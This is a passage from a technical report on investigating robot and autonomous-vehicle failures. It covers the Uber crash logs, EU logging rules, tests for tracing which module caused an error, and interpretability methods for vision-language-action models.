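| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use her past movement to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second in such cases and rely on the human operator. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car at 39 mph.

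These logs were useful because they recorded the output of each stage, whereas a log of the brakes alone would have shown only that the car barely slowed down. The sensors had detected her in time, but the classification and predicted path were wrong. Uber's limits allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping from about 44 mph within those limits takes roughly 42 metres, the distance the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough, but the system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

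The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Separate records also helped to check the operator's account. She said she had been using the system's tablet, but its log showed no interaction from her in the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

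The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have stopped the car but was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and because the brake module had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent braking commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving.

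Volvo's driver-assistance functions were off, so the module that normally recorded them stored nothing about them. Investigators could check Uber's speed data against other Volvo modules, but those modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman. For the classifications, investigators relied on data and a playback from Uber, the company under investigation.

Even with all this data, the NTSB couldn't tell whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay. Both events fell within the last 0.2 seconds, so the answer would hardly have changed the findings, but in another crash it could matter whether the software or the person acted first.

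Uber's system could also hand control back to the operator suddenly if data recording failed. That kept the car from driving itself for long without a record, but it also added another way for a part failure to interrupt the drive. A better response for a walking humanoid would be to finish the step, stand still and call someone.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 and moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies them directly.

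Robots will usually fall under the Machinery Regulation instead. In a July 2026 update, AREA (2026), a trade association that tracks EU legislation, still listed it as applying from 20 January 2027. The dates, as of October 2026, are:

| System | Logging duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI for a use named in the AI Act, such as emotion recognition | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
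| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | A log of interventions and safety software versions, available for five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy | Also data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery that contains or is high-risk AI | Further rules that reflect the AI Act's, including those on logs | By 2 August 2028 |

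The European Commission still has to adopt the rules in the last row. Under the AI Act itself, a model that was on the market before its date is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

The European Union also requires machinery to identify its safety-related software at any time and to collect evidence of changes to its software or settings. A robot with five boards must therefore gather version numbers from every board that affects safety. The wording doesn't make clear whether a network that stopped learning before the sale counts as self-evolving, so a careful maker would keep the data for one year anyway.

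Makers have to keep the five-year and one-year records only to prove conformity when a national authority asks, so these provisions don't by themselves give an injured person access. They also cover much less than an engineer needs. Gate decisions from a robot that runs all year take up about 315 GB, while compressed images from one camera would take up 87 TB. A maker could keep the gate decisions and delete the images. It could then prove that the gate limited the hand's speed, but not what the robot saw when it reached for the wrong cup.

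## Finding out why the system acted

When a robot brings the wrong cup, an engineer has to find out which module introduced the error and why. The engineer can often identify the module from the message log. If the vision module sent the blue cup's position under the name "green cup", the log contains the error and the time it entered the system. But it doesn't show whether the cause was evening light, a reflection or a training set with too few green cups.

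An engineer can work through four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare each module's output with the input it received.
2. Replace one message with a corrected one and run the task again.
3. Remove a message and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.
4. Examine the module that these tests point to.

### Comparing outputs with inputs

A module can produce a wrong output because it received a wrong input. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), on teams of language models, therefore attributes a failure to a step only if its inputs were valid and its output was incorrect. *NovaPlan* (2026), on a system for robot arms, attributes a failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. By that rule, the system's weakest stages were 3D object tracking, with a failure rate of 20.0 percent, and depth estimation, with 12.9 percent.

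*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) judges the modules of a simulated self-driving car in a similar way. It compares the perception module's output with the true positions of other vehicles. It then shifts the vehicles' true paths by the perception module's error before comparing them with the predicted paths, so that inherited errors don't count against the prediction module. The planning module only has to avoid the objects as the earlier modules reported them. On a real robot, an engineer has to reconstruct the true positions from stored images, a second camera or tape measurements.

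Finding a wrong output doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and added random errors to one module's output at a time. Errors of up to 0.1 metres in the planned path led to a failure in about 3 percent of drives, and errors of up to 0.5 metres did so in about 31 percent. Several modules can also go wrong together. Two earlier testing tools produced 363 collisions, and in 237 of them the team couldn't pin the errors on a single module.

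A system can fail even when each module does what its designers intended. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that walks up to a person, greets them and presents an object. The navigation module reported success once the robot reached the right place, but the greeting module also needed it to face the person. In a separate test of that handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed. Adding the missing condition to the interface fixed the problem.

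Fixing another handoff in the same task required smaller robot steps, because no change to the messages could solve the problem. The robot had to stop within a zone 30 centimetres wide, and its smallest step was 20 centimetres. The remaining 10 centimetres were about as large as its movement error, so it often missed the zone even though both modules used the correct conditions.

### Replacing a message

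If correcting one message prevents a failure, the error in that message contributed to the failure. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the module they suspected with the correct one. This prevented 89.2 percent of the failures they had traced to perception and 89.3 percent of those traced to prediction. It prevented all the failures traced to planning and control, but in those cases the replacement was to brake, which can prevent a collision whatever caused it.

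Sometimes the engineer needs to keep a message the same and change how it is handled next. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) did this with a language model that plans for several robots, sending identical plans through two versions of the software that dispatches them. One version wrongly dispatched 9 of 35 faulty steps and the other dispatched none. Because the plans were identical, they can't explain the difference.

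If correcting a module's output doesn't improve the result, that module may still be faulty, because another module may also be failing. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested this with simulated household tasks, measuring how much of each task the robot completed before the first step it missed. Perfect plans alone didn't help the movement model π0.5, which completed 6.6 percent with the usual planner and 6.3 percent with perfect plans. Perfect movements helped the planner, but only raised completion from about 10 percent to 34.1 percent. With both, the robot completed everything. An engineer who had tried only perfect plans might have wrongly concluded that the planner was fine.

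It's therefore worth correcting messages in combination as well. Three suspect modules give only eight combinations, including the one with no corrections.

Random errors are a poor substitute in tests for a module's real errors. In *PRISM* (2026), a simulated household robot succeeded in 74.0 percent of tasks with a perfect list of visible objects and in 64.0 percent when the list randomly lost 40 percent of its entries. With a real vision-language model, success fell to 62.0 percent, which the paper attributes to errors that followed a pattern. The test had only 45 tasks, too few to distinguish 64.0 percent from 62.0 percent.

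Each version also needs several runs. Suppose the robot takes the wrong cup in 30 percent of reruns with nothing changed. It would take the right cup five times in a row by luck 17 percent of the time, and ten times in a row about 3 percent of the time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), on software agents, avoids full reruns because later events can differ for unrelated reasons. It keeps the history fixed, edits the information available at one decision, and compares several outputs from before and after the edit. This method works well for a language module, but an arm policy still needs a simulator or the real robot.

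### Removing a message

Removing a message tests whether the robot needed it. The engineer should keep the heartbeat running during the test, because otherwise the watchdog will stop the arm whether or not the robot needed the removed message.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several vision-language-action models an empty instruction in the LIBERO simulator, and the result depended on the scene. In one set of tasks the scene usually makes the target clear, while in the other the same scene allows several goals.

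| Model | Clear target: with instruction → without | Several possible goals: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |

An engineer who tested OpenVLA-OFT only on the first set might conclude that it ignores instructions. For the cup robot, both cups have to be in view during the test. Even a model that needs its instruction may not follow its meaning. π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 runs when the team told it not to.

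A backup can also hide a cause. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, gives an invented example in which a robot drives at 1 metre a second towards a person 2 metres away. One component detects the person and triggers the brakes, a faulty one blocks the braking, and a drive component speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its set speed. If an engineer switches off the faulty component, the acceleration at speed v becomes

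a = −2 + 4(1 − v)

This is zero at 0.5 metres a second, so the robot keeps approaching at half speed and still gets too close. The engineer might wrongly rule out the faulty component. That component's effect appears only if the engineer also holds the drive component at zero, as it was during the original failure.

The same thing could happen with the cup robot if the arm policy has its own camera. Removing the vision module's message might change nothing because the policy finds a cup by itself. Ko warns that such tests can also force the system into combinations it would never produce, which weakens the conclusion. This may explain why the robot in OpenHelix did worse with a slow model whose images had been removed than with no slow model.

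### A worked example

Suppose a green cup stands on a counter with a blue cup 20 centimetres to its right. A person says "bring me the green cup", and the robot brings the blue one. The possible results point to different modules:

| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the transcript with the goal | The transcript contains "green cup", the goal "blue cup" | Language |
| Compare the reported position with the stored image | "Green cup" has the blue cup's position | Vision |
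| Compare the arm's target with the reported position | The target is 20 cm to the right | Motor control |
| Correct the goal only | The robot takes the green cup | Language |
| Correct the position only | The robot takes the green cup | Vision |
| Correct both | The hand still goes to the blue cup | Motor control, or an input missing from the log |
| Remove the position but keep the heartbeat | The hand still goes to the blue cup | The arm policy can find a cup without the message |

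Suppose the transcript and goal are right but the position is wrong. If the robot takes the blue cup in all ten runs with the original position and the green cup in all ten with the corrected one, the vision module introduced the error.

To find out why, the engineer can rerun the vision module on the stored image, changing one thing at a time. If correcting the colour balance fixes the label, the lighting probably caused the error. If the engineer swaps the cups and the module still labels the one on the right "green cup", it's probably relying on position.

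Language errors can be harder to notice. *Physical Agentic AI* describes a planner that was asked to carry a cube to a "rooftop helipad" that didn't exist. When the planner had little information, it invented a skill or kept the impossible destination, and a simple check could catch either error. With a full list of valid places, it chose a real but wrong one. Similarly, if the cup robot's memory contained only the blue cup, its language module could substitute that cup for the one requested, and a check for valid names would miss the error.

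The engineer should also ask whether the robot had the information it needed. *RoboQuest* (2026), which tests recent general-purpose models as robot controllers, separates wrong decisions from missing evidence by checking which images reached the model. If a kettle hid the green cup in every image, teaching the robot to look behind the kettle would help, but a better vision model wouldn't.

Software can do some of this sorting. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a robot that grasps an object in one stage and plans the rest of the movement in another. People who checked the 58 failures on a real robot agreed with the software about which stage was responsible in 49 of them (84.5 percent). That is good enough for deciding which failures to examine first, but a person needs to check the evidence after a serious accident.

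### What the messages leave out

All these tests start from the log, and a log of ROS 2 topics can omit the information that mattered most.

| Missing from the log | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| State kept inside a module | The arm policy still has movements stored from the previous plan | Log the stored movements, or at least their age |
| A sensor wired directly to the fast policy | The wrist camera guides the last 10 cm of the reach | Save its images on the policy's board, with their numbers |
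| Shared memory outside the middleware | The vector that Helix's slow model leaves for its fast policy | Have the program that writes the vector also save it, with a number and time |
| A closed board from another company | A motor controller changes commands by its own rules | Measure the actual movement and require access to logs in the contract |
| A remote model | The provider updates the language model overnight | Save every request, reply and version name |

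The version of a remote model that the robot used may no longer exist when an investigation starts. Engineers can still use the saved replies to rerun the rest of the robot, but they can't test how the old model would have responded to a different request. Sending the remote model the same set of requests every day can at least reveal that something has changed. If the model runs locally, keeping its files avoids the problem.

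A module's report that it succeeded is also weak evidence. In 20 simulated episodes of the greeting task, Li and colleagues found ten failures, and in six of them the modules on both sides of the failed handoff had reported success. Their software checks each report against the robot's position and images. On a real robot, it identified the right kind of handoff fault in two of three failed or partly failed episodes, but three episodes are too few to show how reliable it is.

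### Looking inside a neural network

Once the evidence points to a neural network, the engineer can vary its inputs, as with the two cups, or study its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Researchers have developed several ways to study activations, most of them originally for language models.

A probe is a simple formula trained to read a concept, such as the type of instruction, from the activations. The activations can encode a concept that doesn't affect the movement. Grant and colleagues could use probes to read the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy in every language-capable model they tested, including those whose behaviour often hardly depended on it.

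A single activation rarely has one clear meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network has to represent more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate the mixture into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might correspond to closing the gripper. Researchers test whether the policy uses that feature by steering, which means holding the feature at a large value while the policy runs.

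Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used steering to change the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real arm, without retraining either model. Their interventions affected qualities such as speed and lifting height. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the team chose the features in advance so that they could compare their readings with known values. According to Grant and colleagues, that method could also change which object π0.5 picked.

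Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded the activations in the last layers of π0.5's movement-generating part during one task, then inserted them while the model was doing another task in a different scene. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6 percent of the time. The figure was 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5. When judged by the speed of the hand instead, GR00T followed the recorded task only 6.7 percent of the time.

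The team repeated the test on a real arm with a soft toy and some blocks. With activations recorded during the block task, the arm did that task in all 26 trials, although its instruction was to move the toy. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials. Random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in one of 48 trials. When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still went to that position in all 50 trials. If another block was there, the arm picked it up.

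These activations therefore seem to encode a place to reach for rather than the identity of an object. That would help explain why small changes in a scene can make such models fail. But it doesn't prove that an ordinary wrong grasp has this cause, because the same arm did go to the moved object without the inserted activations. The test also put activations from one scene into another, and Ko objects that a real failure might never produce such values.

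Ko argues more broadly that knowing which concepts a model contains doesn't identify the cause of a particular failure. To find the cause, an investigator has to reproduce the failure, change a component at any moment, allow for backups, and follow the robot to the end of the task. Ko concludes that no existing type of method meets all these conditions. The argument relies on the invented braking example and assumes an accurate simulator, so nobody has yet shown that the full procedure works on a real robot model.

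*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies how different changes in wording affect the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movement. Such work could eventually help an engineer see why "the green one" and "the green cup" led to different grasps. For now, changing the image or wording and watching the robot is usually quicker and easier to interpret.

### Explaining a log in plain language

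Most people who own a robot can't read a ROS 2 recording. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes RONAR, which uses a language model to turn robot data into a running account. It combines camera images, joint positions and the task plan, including which earlier steps succeeded. It picks out moments when something changes, summarises each kind of data in words and writes the account. The user can choose short alerts, a general description or full technical detail.

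The team recorded 70 runs of a Stretch robot doing four household tasks, with 76 failures in total. In a study, 24 participants rated RONAR's accounts 4.50 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.13 for the next best method, which gave the raw data directly to a language model. In a second test, participants found and explained failures faster and more accurately with RONAR than with video alone. Adding raw sensor data to the video didn't make them more accurate.

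RONAR was slow and costly to run, and it missed some failures that people could easily spot. The test covered one robot in one home. Selecting key moments also loses information. At one setting, RONAR kept about 51 of 1,018 frames, and these covered 64 percent of the failures. It would have to explain the other failures using frames from before or after them.

A fluent explanation can also give the wrong reason. If the log shows that the gripper closed on the blue cup, a language model may write that the robot confused the colours, when the arm policy might instead have ignored a correct position. The explanation is a hypothesis to check with a replacement test. Later work ties explanations more closely to evidence. For example, the software in *DeepInsight II* must cite the part of the recording that supports each diagnosis, and gives none when the evidence is too weak.

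### Modular systems against single models

The strongest argument for modular systems is that engineers can isolate a fault by experiment. Pyo and colleagues could supply perfect plans because the planner and the movement model exchanged commands with a known meaning. An engineer can't replace "the position of the green cup" in a single network without first finding out where and how the network represents it. According to Häon and colleagues, methods for interpreting and steering vision-language-action models are far behind those for traditional robot software, which uses explicit models of movement and control.

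However, modularity may only narrow the search. If the fault is in a vision network, the engineer still has to find out why that network failed. And as with the greeting robot, the fault may lie in an assumption about how two modules work together, which neither module's log records.

The case for a single model on one board is that investigators can record everything in one place. With the model's files, the original inputs and the random numbers, they can rerun a decision and inspect each layer. They couldn't do this if half the system ran on a closed board or a company's server.

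Even complete data can be hard to understand. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders that reproduced over 95 percent of the variation in π0.5's activations. When they averaged over the steps of a movement and fed the result back into the policy, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. The small part that was missing, or the timing lost in the averaging, was essential. The whole study took more than 420,000 runs, far more than most accident investigations could carry out.

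None of these studies compared how often investigators found the cause of the same failure in a modular robot and in an undivided one. The evidence supports the narrower claim that readable interfaces make it easier to find where an error began. Explaining a network's decision requires access to its files and inputs, which the owner of a closed single model may also lack.

### Module boundaries and board boundaries

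Separate modules with readable messages make a robot easier to inspect, though people often credit the separate boards. An engineer can read and replace a message such as "green cup, x, y, z" even if the modules exchanging it share a board. Nobody can read a latent vector, and moving the vision network that produces it to its own board doesn't change that.

When modules run on separate boards, an investigator can record the traffic on the cable between them. This can help when a vendor provides no logs, as long as the traffic isn't encrypted. But the separation also gives the investigator another clock to correct for and adds a place where messages can get lost. A designer who wants a robot that people can inspect can therefore choose readable interfaces first, then decide how many boards to use based on speed, power and safety.

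Even within a single network, different parts can hold different information. In several of the models that Grant and colleagues tested, the vision-language part mainly held the goal and the movement part held the coordinates. In four of five models, changing the vision-language part's activations could restore the right goal when the instruction was missing. Developers could also train a network to output the name and position of its target with each movement, but an engineer would still have to test whether the hand follows that target.
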